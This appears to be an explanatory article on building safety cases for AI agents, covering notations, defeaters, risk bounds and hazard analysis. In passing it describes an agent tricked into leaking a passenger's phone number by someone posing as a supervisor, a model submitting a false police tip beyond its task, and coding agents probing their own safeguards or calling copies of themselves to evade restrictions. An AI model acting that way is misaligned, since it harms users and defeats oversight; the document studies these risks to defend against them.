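# Safety cases and assurance metrics for deploying AI agents

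## What a safety case is and why AI agents are hard to assure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write them for their regulators, and defence contractors write them for the UK armed forces. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have also sketched safety cases for AI models. Safety cases are difficult to write for AI agents, which read files, send messages or run code over several steps. Much of what engineers normally put into a safety case does not exist for a component that learned its behaviour from data.

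An assurance case is an argument whose top claim may concern safety, security, reliability or some other property. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety.

### The definition and its demands

Most writers quote the definition of a safety case in the UK Ministry of Defence standard *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for "a given application ...". Under this definition, an author has to state a claim, a use and an environment.

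Saying that a system is safe means making a claim about how much risk remains and why nobody should spend more to remove it. The Ministry defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so somebody has to decide what level is tolerable. It defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Under British practice, a tolerable risk must also be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

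The use matters because an argument about one task seldom covers another. A safety case for a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday leave does not show that the same chatbot can safely approve it. The environment matters for much the same reason. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide by the Ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the example of a stationary vehicle, which may be safe in a parking space but unsafe in the middle lane of a motorway. Engineers record such conditions as the operational design domain, the limits within which they claim the system is safe.

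The definition puts the argument first because the argument explains why the evidence is relevant. Authors often draw it as a diagram. The Ministry also wants diverse kinds of evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole case, and engineering work that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. Dstl says that a team that has found no counter-evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough.

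A regulator or customer usually reads a safety case report, which summarizes the safety case at one stage. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry's guidance for its project teams, work on the case itself begins at the concept stage, when the team sets requirements, and continues through design and manufacture into service.

### Where the practice came from

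Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Other industries followed after their own disasters. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 killed 167 people, and the first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. The Ministry of Defence issued an interim edition of its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* in 1991 and replaced it in 1996; the 2023 text is the eighth issue.

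This history reflects a change in how regulators work. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator lists what a product must contain or what its maker must do, and an inspector checks for compliance. Under goal-setting rules, the regulator states the required result, and the company must argue that its chosen methods achieve it. For example, the UK nuclear regulator ONR leaves the content and level of detail of a safety case to the company responsible for the site. Habli and colleagues argue that the people who build and run a system are best placed to choose the methods, and that fixed rules may lag behind the technology in a fast-changing industry. The second reason explains much of the appeal of goal-setting rules for AI.

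A safety case can still include checklists as part of its evidence. Wilkinson notes, in a review of a critical paper on safety cases, that Cullen recommended both types of rule. The Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to contain evidence of compliance with the relevant laws and standards.

Goal-setting creates a conflict of interest, because the company that writes the argument also wants it to succeed. The usual warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, described an accident waiting to happen, in which seven factors combined over three decades. His review made the Nimrod the standard example of "paper safety", engineers' term for a safety case produced as a bureaucratic exercise that does little to make the aircraft safer. Critics add that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of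 regulation. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that industries have adopted it largely because it looks sensible.

So the track record is a weaker reason to use safety cases for AI than it first appears. It is weaker still if AI developers use the term without following the practice, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) complains they do. The paper observes that the published safety case sketches for the most capable AI models mostly argue from tests at the point of release. By its account, an aircraft engine is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. I think this describes aerospace correctly. It is harder to say whether AI developers have comparable engineering decisions to cite, and the answer depends on how learning affects the development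 process.

### What a learned component takes away

Engineers of conventional software start from a specification of what the program must do and must never do. They break each requirement into smaller ones until each is precise enough to test, and they record the links between levels in both directions. The Ministry of Defence demands this two-way traceability for every safety requirement because, without it, nobody can tell what a passed low-level test contributes to the top-level claim. Reviewers can read the code that implements a requirement. Testers can repeat a test and compare the result with a known correct answer, and when a test fails, a programmer can usually find the lines to change.

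A learning-enabled system has at least one function that comes from data rather than explicit rules. For that function, most of this chain breaks, though some parts break more than others.

The first thing missing is a complete specification, because developers use machine learning largely where they cannot write the rules down. Nobody has a complete description of how a pedestrian looks to a camera, or of a helpful reply to an angry customer. Training data supplies part of the specification through examples, such as pictures labelled as cats, but Dstl warns that an algorithm may also learn unwanted relationships from the data. The loss function, the formula that scores outputs during training, supplies another part. In choosing it, the developer decides, perhaps without noticing, whether mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than any other mistake.

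Traceability is also largely lost, because a developer cannot normally point to the part of a trained network that carries out a particular requirement. The Ministry accepts in its standard that contractors may be unable to trace requirements to the implementation of a machine-learning system, and asks them for alternative arguments. This concession is sensible, but assurance then depends on arguments that contractors must devise themselves.

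Reviewers can still check the code that runs the model for ordinary bugs. But the behaviour of interest depends on the learned parameters, which in a large language model are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

Repeatable testing carries over to AI agents best, because developers can freeze a model and run the same inputs through it again. However, language models often sample their output at random, so a single run of each test is not enough. A bigger problem is that for open-ended tasks there may be no easy way to describe the correct output in advance, although some tasks have a checkable result, such as code that must pass a set of tests. A failed test also gives developers little guidance on how to fix the model, since retraining on the failed case may change behaviour elsewhere. As Dstl cautions, a good score on a test set supports confidence mainly in performance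 on that data. It may reveal little about when and how the algorithm will fail on other inputs.

Unexpected behaviour in conventional software is normally a defect, but the Ministry notes that autonomous systems, which choose their own course of action, may display it by design. This further complicates assurance, because somebody has to examine each instance and decide whether it is the flexibility the customer wanted or counter-evidence to the safety case.

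### The agent as a configuration

The remaining evidence concerns how the component behaves and everything around it. For an agent, the surroundings matter a good deal. An agent is a model together with the software, tools and permissions it uses to take actions over several steps. The software passes text to the model, sends the model's requests to tools such as a mail program or a database, returns the results and controls when the agent stops. The permissions determine what those tools may access. Habli and colleagues note that AI systems in general typically combine models with traditional software, hardware and human operators, and they conclude that examining the model alone cannot establish safety.

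Suppose a company connects a language model to the mailbox of its accounts department. In one configuration, the agent can read messages and save draft replies, and a clerk reads every draft before sending it. In another, the same model can send mail and pay invoices without approval. A fraudster posing as a known supplier sends a new bank account number, and the model accepts the message as genuine. In the first configuration, the clerk has a chance to catch the mistaken draft, but in the second, the company loses the money. A test of the model on its own would give the same score for both, because the model and its error are identical.

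The safer configuration can also become unsafe without any malfunction in the agent. A clerk who has to check five hundred drafts a day may stop reading them carefully, and Dstl warns against designs whose safety needs superhuman effort from users. Or somebody may set the mail program to send everything in the drafts folder at midnight, so that saving a draft amounts to sending it. The Ministry of Defence describes this kind of event when it notes that a normal function can lead to hazardous behaviour in a new context. A safety case for an agent therefore has to name the model version, the surrounding software, the tools and the permissions, and its claim covers only that combination.

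### Reliability, safety and bounded behaviour

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its users want. Safety concerns the harm a system causes, whether or not it is working as intended. The Ministry applies its safety standard to reliability only where unreliability creates a risk to life.

Reliability and safety can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. One agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and fails on 10% of them, but whenever it fails, it stops and asks a clerk. It causes 1,000 interruptions a day and makes no wrong payments. A second agent handles the same number and fails on only 0.1%, or ten a day, but in one failure out of ten it pays a fraudster. The second agent fails a hundred times less often, yet it loses the company money every day. Even a fully reliable agent can do harm by carrying out a harmful instruction exactly. Most published comparisons of agents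 report task success rates, which are therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone has sorted the failures by consequence. Constant refusal can make an agent safer but less useful. Dstl remarks of vehicles that a system that spends most of its time in a stationary safe state isn't much use.

The Ministry's standard covers harm to people but not damage to property or the environment where nobody is hurt. Many harms from software agents are lost money, deleted records or disclosed secrets. An author who wants a safety case to cover those harms has to include them in the claim.

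Claims about agents often come down to saying that their behaviour is bounded, which can mean three different things.

- **A bound on actions** limits what the agent can do at all. An agent without credentials for the payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever its model outputs. The evidence concerns the permissions and the mechanism that enforces them, and the model hardly enters into it. Dstl regards statements of the form "the system should never" as especially valuable for assurance. Their weakness is that permitted actions can still do harm, alone or in combination: an agent that may read confidential files and may also send mail can leak the files.
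- **A bound on frequency** limits how often harmful actions occur, for example to fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. The evidence is mostly statistical, and it holds only for tasks and conditions like those in which somebody measured the rate. A low rate can still add up to many harmful events, because exposure grows with the number of copies in use and the time for which they run.
- **A bound on severity** limits how much damage a harmful action can do once it has happened. Payment caps and backups of deleted files work in this way. The evidence concerns the environment in which the agent acts, and the usual gap is accumulation, since many small losses can pass under a cap on each one.

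The bounds on frequency and severity correspond to the two parts of the Ministry's definition of risk. A bound on actions comes closest to elimination, the Ministry's most preferred way of dealing with hazards. Monitoring is its least preferred.

A safety case can also combine the bounds. Suppose an agent handles *N* tasks a month, and each task allows at most one harmful action. If *p* is the highest justified rate of harmful actions per task and *s* is the largest loss from one such action, the expected monthly loss is at most *N* × *p* × *s*. With 20,000 invoices, a rate of one in 10,000 and a cap of £50 on each payment, the expected loss is at most £100. But if an attacker finds a message that deceives the model every time, that rate no longer holds, and the cap on single payments still allows a loss of £1 million in the month. A further cap of £500 on the month's total payments would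 hold even then, provided that the payment system enforces it and the agent has no permission to change it.

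## How the argument is built and challenged

A safety case starts from one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. The argument can be written in ordinary prose, but *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that prose cases usually suffer from ambiguous English and constant cross-references that interrupt the argument. A diagram avoids much of this.

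### Two notations

The most widely used notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, publishes the full definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which has only three basic elements.

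| GSN element | Shape | What it holds | Nearest equivalent in CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning from smaller claims to a larger one | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, or the conditions of use | Usually text within a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the argument relies on but does not support | A claim labelled as an assumption |
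| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a strategy | Text within the argument |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run from the claim to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed that goal.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises wording each goal, assumption and justification as a single statement that is either true or false. For example, a writer could use "The payment service rejects refunds larger than the fare" but not "Payment testing", because the latter makes no claim that anyone could disagree with.

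Assumptions and justifications sit at the edge of the diagram, but they deserve close reading. Adelard, the safety consultancy behind CAE, defines an assumption as a proposition without support in the argument. SCSC's *GSN and SACM*, which translates GSN into a common data format for assurance cases, gives justifications a similar status by classing them as axiomatic. An author can therefore move a doubtful claim from the goals to a justification, where the notation no longer requires evidence for it.

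CAE is a little stricter than GSN about stating the reasoning. A GSN author may connect a goal directly to smaller goals and leave out the strategy, whereas a CAE author normally includes an argument to explain why the lower claims are enough to support the higher one. Otherwise, authors can translate most cases between the two notations.

### A refund agent for an airline

Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle refunds in its web chat. Before diagramming its safety argument, the airline needs a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, count this among the most difficult and failure-prone steps in engineering a critical system. They also stress that hazards lie in a system's environment, so the airline has to study its passengers, payments and fraudsters as well as its model.

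The agent in this invented example has three tools. One checks a passenger's identity by sending a code to the email address on the booking. Another looks up bookings. The third requests a refund from the payment service, which is conventional software. The payment service calculates the amount from the fare rules and from a reason that the model selects after reading the chat. A passenger who is ill gets the full fare back, and one who has changed plans gets only the airport taxes. The service issues a refund only with a valid code, and only to the card used to buy the ticket.

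The lookup tool is less restrictive. The airline built it for call-centre staff, and it opens any booking. Only the agent's written instructions tell it not to discuss one passenger's details with another.

In GSN, the argument might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The agent is acceptably safe to issue refunds through the airline's web chat.
  - Context: The claim covers one model version, its software, the three tools and their permissions.
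  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means, for a month of 20,000 refund requests, an expected loss of at most £5,000 from wrong refunds and at most one expected disclosure of personal data.
  - Assumption: The booking database is correct.
- Strategy: Argue separately over each hazard that the analysis identified.
  - Justification: Staff from payments, security and customer service carried out the analysis and read past complaints.
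- Goal 2: Refunds of the wrong amount cost at most £4,000 a month.
  - Solution: The payment service's calculations match 5,000 past refunds that accountants checked.
  - Solution: In 1,000 test chats, the agent chose the wrong reason twice.
- Goal 3: Refunds to the wrong customer cost at most £1,000 a month.
  - Solution: Code review and tests show that the payment service enforces the identity check and pays only the original card.
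- Goal 4: The agent discloses another passenger's data at most once a month.
  - Solution: Staff tried to extract other passengers' details in 3,000 test chats and never succeeded.

The claim about amounts depends partly on the model. At two errors in 1,000 chats, the airline could expect about 40 errors a month. If the average error is £80, the expected loss is £3,200 a month. That is under the limit, but two errors are too few for a reliable estimate. If the true rate were twice as high, the expected loss would be £6,400. The airline can reduce this uncertainty by running more chats, and the fare limits the loss from each error.

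The claim about the wrong customer hardly depends on the model, because the payment service enforces the rule whatever the model outputs. Someone who controls a passenger's mailbox could still pass the identity check, but the money would go back to the original card.

The weakest inference in the case is the step from 3,000 clean tests to the claim about disclosure in live use. Nothing outside the model prevents a disclosure. The airline's own staff also chose the attacks, and a fraudster will choose different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize AI companies that fix a model's faults mainly by adjusting the model, which they compare to the fox guarding the henhouse. The same criticism applies to an airline that relies on written instructions to its agent to prevent disclosures.

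### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small drone and the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The evidence might be a wind reading taken on the ground.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, an identical drone has just crashed in the same wind.
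- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The wind gauge may be broken.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The gauge works, but the wind may be stronger or more turbulent higher up, which is the doubt that Gohar and colleagues raise.

Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss, because every statement that the author wrote down may be true.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method in which defeaters are central. Its standard is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that a safety case's author must believe the top claim and be confident that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change that belief. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows only five kinds of step in the argument: making a claim more precise, substituting one claim for another, splitting a claim into parts,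 calculating a value from other values, and attaching evidence.

Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim counts as true only if everything beneath it is true. If someone attaches a doubt to a claim and nobody has investigated it, that claim and every claim above it become unsupported. A false subclaim leaves its parent unsupported rather than false, because the parent might still be true for reasons the author has not given.

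Splitting a claim into parts normally requires a "sideclaim" that the parts cover everything, and the sideclaim needs its own support. In the airline's GSN version, a justification about who attended the hazard analysis was enough. An assessor who had to defend the hazard list as complete might notice that a refund also cancels the seat. If the agent mistakes "Could I get my money back if I cancelled?" for a request, the passenger loses the flight, and none of the three hazards covers that.

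Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what the measurement is supposed to show. In the airline's case, the measured claim is that 3,000 attacks produced no disclosure. The useful claim is that the agent rarely discloses data in live use. To judge the step between them, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a confirmation measure such as

log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ],

where *E* is the evidence and *C* the useful claim. Evidence is strong if it is likely when the claim is true and unlikely when the claim is false. The numbers may be rough, or the author may just reason in words.

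Suppose a reviewer learns that the staff took their 3,000 attacks from a list that the developers had also used when writing the agent's instructions. This is an undercutting defeater. The test results are accurate, but a clean result was likely whether or not the agent was discreet. If its probability was 95% for a discreet agent and 90% for an indiscreet one, the measure (using base-10 logarithms) is only 0.02, and the disclosure claim is unsupported. With new attacks from outsiders, the probabilities might be 90% and 10%, which would raise the measure to 0.95.

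So the airline hires outside testers. One poses as an airline supervisor, and the agent reveals another passenger's phone number. The trick works every time. This result is a rebutting defeater, because anyone who learns the trick can cause far more than one disclosure a month. The airline must change the system or the claim, because the risk is too large to accept.

The best repair is to restrict the lookup tool so that it opens only the booking whose code the passenger has entered. The disclosure claim then depends mainly on conventional code that engineers can review and test. The defeater stays in the case as a comment, with a note on how the airline dealt with it, so that nobody later removes the restriction because it is inconvenient. People who travel together may still share a booking and see each other's details, which is a smaller problem. The airline can hide those details or accept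 the problem as a residual risk, with a written justification of its likelihood and impact.

Assurance 2.0 lets authors attach probabilities to claims as well, though mainly to decide where a case needs more work.

Some engineers build the whole case out of defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, which Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed from an idea of Francis Bacon's, the author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason why it might be. For the airline, those reasons would include a lookup tool that opens the wrong booking and an identity check that accepts the wrong person. If any reason remains, the refutation fails. The approach makes authors look for failures, but it still depends on a complete list of reasons. An airline that overlooked the cancelled seat in its positive argument could overlook it here too. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer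 a positive argument and use eliminative reasoning within it.

### Does the method invite bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to read ambiguous evidence as support. In her view, engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does.

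In his *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years. They left many hazards open or unclassified, and the case was still accepted. He also criticized the use of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Because "acceptably safe" was already written at the top of the chart, the people filling in the rest could end up just trying to confirm it. Some consultants' charts were yards long and had become an end in themselves.

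The Nimrod accident supports the charge of bias better than it supports Leveson's remedy. Much of what went wrong was in the hazard analysis, which is what she recommends, and a team convinced that its aircraft is safe can do that badly too. The accident suggests that a safety case should not be able to pass with unresolved doubts. Assurance 2.0 has such a rule, but it works only if someone records the doubts and the decision-maker respects the result.

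Independent review is the traditional way to challenge a safety argument. Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review process by Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Reviewers first identify the argument, then check that it follows the rules of the notation, then check that it contains enough to assess, and finally criticize the reasoning and look for defeaters.

The final stage matters most, but many reviewers may never get to it properly. An air traffic control case can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment only on how it is presented. They also usually know less about the system than its developers do. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser for the Nimrod, had failed in that role.

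A second reply is to record doubts in a form that other people can check. Gohar and colleagues drew up 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers. Their "defeater card" records who raised a doubt and how they found it, which version and component it affects, and how serious it is. It also covers the response, the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. Rejected doubts stay on file so a later reviewer can check whether the reasons for rejecting them still hold. This should make it harder to drop an awkward question quietly. But they have tried the cards on only two systems and have not yet run user studies. A company could also fill a register with trivial doubts and refute them all.

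Robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer is lacking and hard to get, because industries tend to adopt them after a disaster, along with many other reforms. If accidents then fall, the other reforms may be the cause, or the fall may simply reflect that an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one.

Civil aviation offers at best indirect evidence that safety cases work. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that an implementation met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to faulty requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Requiring a safety argument to justify its list of hazards is meant to catch such mistakes. But airliner software was developed mostly under detailed standards, so its safety record can't be credited to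 safety cases. A controlled experiment could at least test whether reviewers find more planted hazards with a structured safety case than with the same evidence in an ordinary report.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

A case can take months to write and review, so researchers have tried to give parts of the work to language models. Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed this research for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and found 14 works, only eight of which described a test of efficacy.

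Graydon and Lehman concluded from the tests that nobody had demonstrated efficacy. Four works tested a model's knowledge of notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce something that people had written. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the human-written defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. But the published examples predated the models' training cut-offs, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

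Later work suggests that models struggle more with the links between a case's elements than with the elements themselves. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human-written cases from two earlier studies. GPT-4o's cases had counterparts for 99% of the human-written elements in one set and 75% in the other. The links agreed much less, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50 for the two sets. F1 accounts for both missed and false links, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

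This suggests that GPT-4o is better at listing claims and evidence than at connecting them into an argument. The finding is tentative, though, because the original machine-written cases had no links, and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them afterwards. The average similarity between texts was also very low, so the high percentages may overstate how well the model did. Two competent engineers might also structure the same case differently.

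Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained a classifier that told machine-written cases from human-written ones with an F1 score of about 0.94. Their dataset had 217 machine-written cases in GSN but only seven human-written ones. Another 39 human-written cases were in a different format, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize formats.

A language model can also search a company's documents for evidence. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this for a wildfire monitoring system and wrote 70 cases in CAE form about seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in those cases, 49 (13.8%) had no link to a source document. The other 307 had a reference, but the measure does not show whether the source was correct or supported the claim.

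To check the reasoning, the researchers trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. One version was 88% accurate on a test set of only 24 pairs from an outside audit. The product's owner, a co-author of the paper, separately rated a sample of that version's judgements and considered only 41.7% technically correct. The two figures come from different exercises, but a safety team would want to understand the gap before relying on the model.

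Yu and colleagues used language models to review cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put these into prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which did best. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and gave advice too generic to use, so Yu and colleagues still want human reviewers. The scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but for safety, the share of serious flaws that a reviewer misses matters more.

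Attacks on a case, called defeaters, are even harder to measure because experts disagree about what makes a good one. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) reanalysed 171 machine-written defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their "why" scores matched for 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%, and chance would have produced about 57% agreement. Agreement on the other scores was better but never more than moderate.

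Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automated rater on defeaters that the experts had scored alike. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, but it had the least guidance where human judgement was most uncertain. It also rates how well a doubt is expressed, and a clearly expressed doubt can still be wrong. The experts' disagreement complicates human review too, because the airline's choice of reviewer could affect which doubts it takes seriously.

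Newer models will probably write better cases than GPT-4o did, but a more polished case may not make the system safer. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, points out that some people produce good cases because they struggle. The airline's engineers might discover the overly permissive lookup tool while working out what to write, and miss it if a language model gave them a finished draft. Graydon and Lehman similarly argue that the hard part is the thinking, so automating the typing may not save much. They also suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to give an engineer a checklist of familiar patterns of doubt. This might work just as well if the model mainly reproduces those patterns.

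## Defining the system, its operating conditions and the acceptable risk

Before arguing that an agent is acceptably safe, someone has to decide what the agent consists of, where it will work, which harms to look for and how much risk is acceptable. Each of these decisions can make the safety case easier to prove but less useful. For example, a company that leaves human reviewers out of its definition of the system doesn't have to show that they read what they are given to review. If it sets no limit on risk, no level of risk would count as too high.

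### The system boundary

Engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the parts the designer controls normally go inside. If the boundary is too small, the argument omits some risks for which the designer is responsible, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody on the team can control.

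A system boundary that includes only the language model is too narrow, partly because the surrounding software can change while the model stays the same. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* gives an example. An agent may place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers, and it checks a live register just before each order. A later update, made to reduce delays, passes technical review and lets the agent rely on the approval status stored when the supplier first joined. Months later, the company removes a supplier that has failed due diligence, but the agent relies on the stored status and sends that supplier another order, worth £40,000.

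The check is part of the software around the model, so a reviewer will see that it has changed only if the system boundary includes that software. The most useful boundary also includes the supplier register and the staff who maintain it, because the company can then claim, and has to show, that a removed supplier stops receiving orders. The suppliers belong outside the boundary. The company can't prove that none of them will ever send a false invoice, so it should assume that some will try.

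This rule is harder to apply when several companies each control part of an agent. The purchasing company can't inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know what the purchasing company's register looks like. If the developer replaces the model with a new version that treats "approval pending" as approval, each company could leave the other to deal with this hazard. The purchasing company is better placed to take responsibility for the whole agent, because only it can see all the parts working together.

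In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew a much wider boundary for coding agents that AI developers use internally. They included the whole company, with the engineers who prompt the agent, the people and software that review its code, and the policies that govern both. But they counted only the company's own losses. If someone stole a model, for example, they would count the lost intellectual property but not the possible danger to the public from a system in unknown hands. They separated the two kinds of loss to keep the analysis manageable. A safety case with the same boundary would need a separate argument about harm to the public.

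### Operating conditions for vehicles and agents

The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is claimed to be safe, is easiest to define for a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157 of 2021 initially allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. The vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave these conditions and ask the driver to take over.

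Speed limits and road barriers mean little to a software agent, but its author can describe the domain in terms of tasks, tools, data, permissions and users. For the purchasing agent, the list might look like this (the spending cap, the register and the rule about suppliers are Wee's, and the rest is invented):

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task types | Reordering items the company already buys | Negotiating a new contract |
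| Tools | Order form, live supplier register | Web browser, email |
| Data | Catalogue, stock levels, past orders | Documents sent by suppliers |
| Permissions | Orders up to £50,000 each, approved suppliers only | Changing the register or the cap |
| Users | Purchasing staff | Suppliers, other companies' agents |

Ordinary software can check the tools, permissions and users before each action. Task types are harder to check because requests arrive in everyday language. "Get us a better deal on printer paper" could mean buying a cheaper brand from the catalogue or negotiating with a supplier. Vehicle designers have a similar problem with "heavy rain", but they can set a threshold in millimetres per hour.

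A safety case should list what the agent may do, because a list of prohibitions leaves everything else open. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a false tip about a sighting to the Philadelphia police, which a spam filter caught.

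Long doubts that this way of working carries over to highly capable systems. He argues that engineers who try to apply it immediately run into the unsolved scientific problems studied in "agent foundations", the theory of what an agent is and how it forms beliefs and pursues goals. He is therefore unsure how to apply safety engineering to such systems, or whether it works for them at all.

Coding agents suggest he has a point, because an agent that can write programs can give itself new tools, so any list of its tools may soon be out of date. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its internal coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards, and that its monitors look for agents calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. It isn't obvious whether such a copy is part of the system or part of its environment. Long also notes that safety engineers usually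 consider harm from intended use and leave out adversarial use. An agent that picks a harmful way of doing an authorized task isn't clearly an example of either.

One reply is that a company can narrow an agent's task until the ordinary methods work, instead of trying to assure a capable model in general. Regulators likewise ask for a safety case for a particular nuclear plant, not for nuclear fission. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes "domain-specific" agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should treat limits on an agent's information, authority and resources as design choices, and build larger systems from several limited agents with explicit interfaces between them.

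The reply works well for the purchasing agent. However capable its model is, the agent can only place orders, so the company can list most of what might go wrong. The reply works less well when customers are paying for open-ended ability. Restricting coding agents to a fixed set of edits would remove most of their value, and letting them run arbitrary code barely limits the tasks they can do. Long's objection remains largely unanswered for the most capable agents, but it is no reason to give up on the many narrower ones.

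### Looking for hazards

Once the boundary and the conditions are settled, engineers look for hazards. Many older techniques, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to the failure of individual parts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson helped develop, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four steps, which Carlucci and colleagues applied to the coding agents of an imaginary AI developer:

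1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and then the hazards that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. One of the losses was that people lose control of the company's code. One of the hazards was that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the safeguards must always match the model's abilities.
2. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. An oversight team and software engineers give commands to the agent, the agent changes the code, and information flows back up. Each controller acts on its own picture of what is happening below, which may be wrong or out of date.
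3. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or to apply it for the wrong length of time. The oversight team's command to shut down an agent is unsafe if the agent is working normally. It also does little good if it arrives after the harmful output.
4. The analysts ask how each of these situations could arise. The oversight team might see the danger but have to wait for internal approval. The warning might be stuck in a queue. The command might have to go through another team, or other software might already have picked up the harmful code.

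Nothing has to break in any of these scenarios, so a search for faulty parts would probably miss them.

The imaginary developer was a composite based on public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on legislation and research. Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one to search the documents for missing parts of the control structure and the other to examine how good controls might weaken in everyday use.

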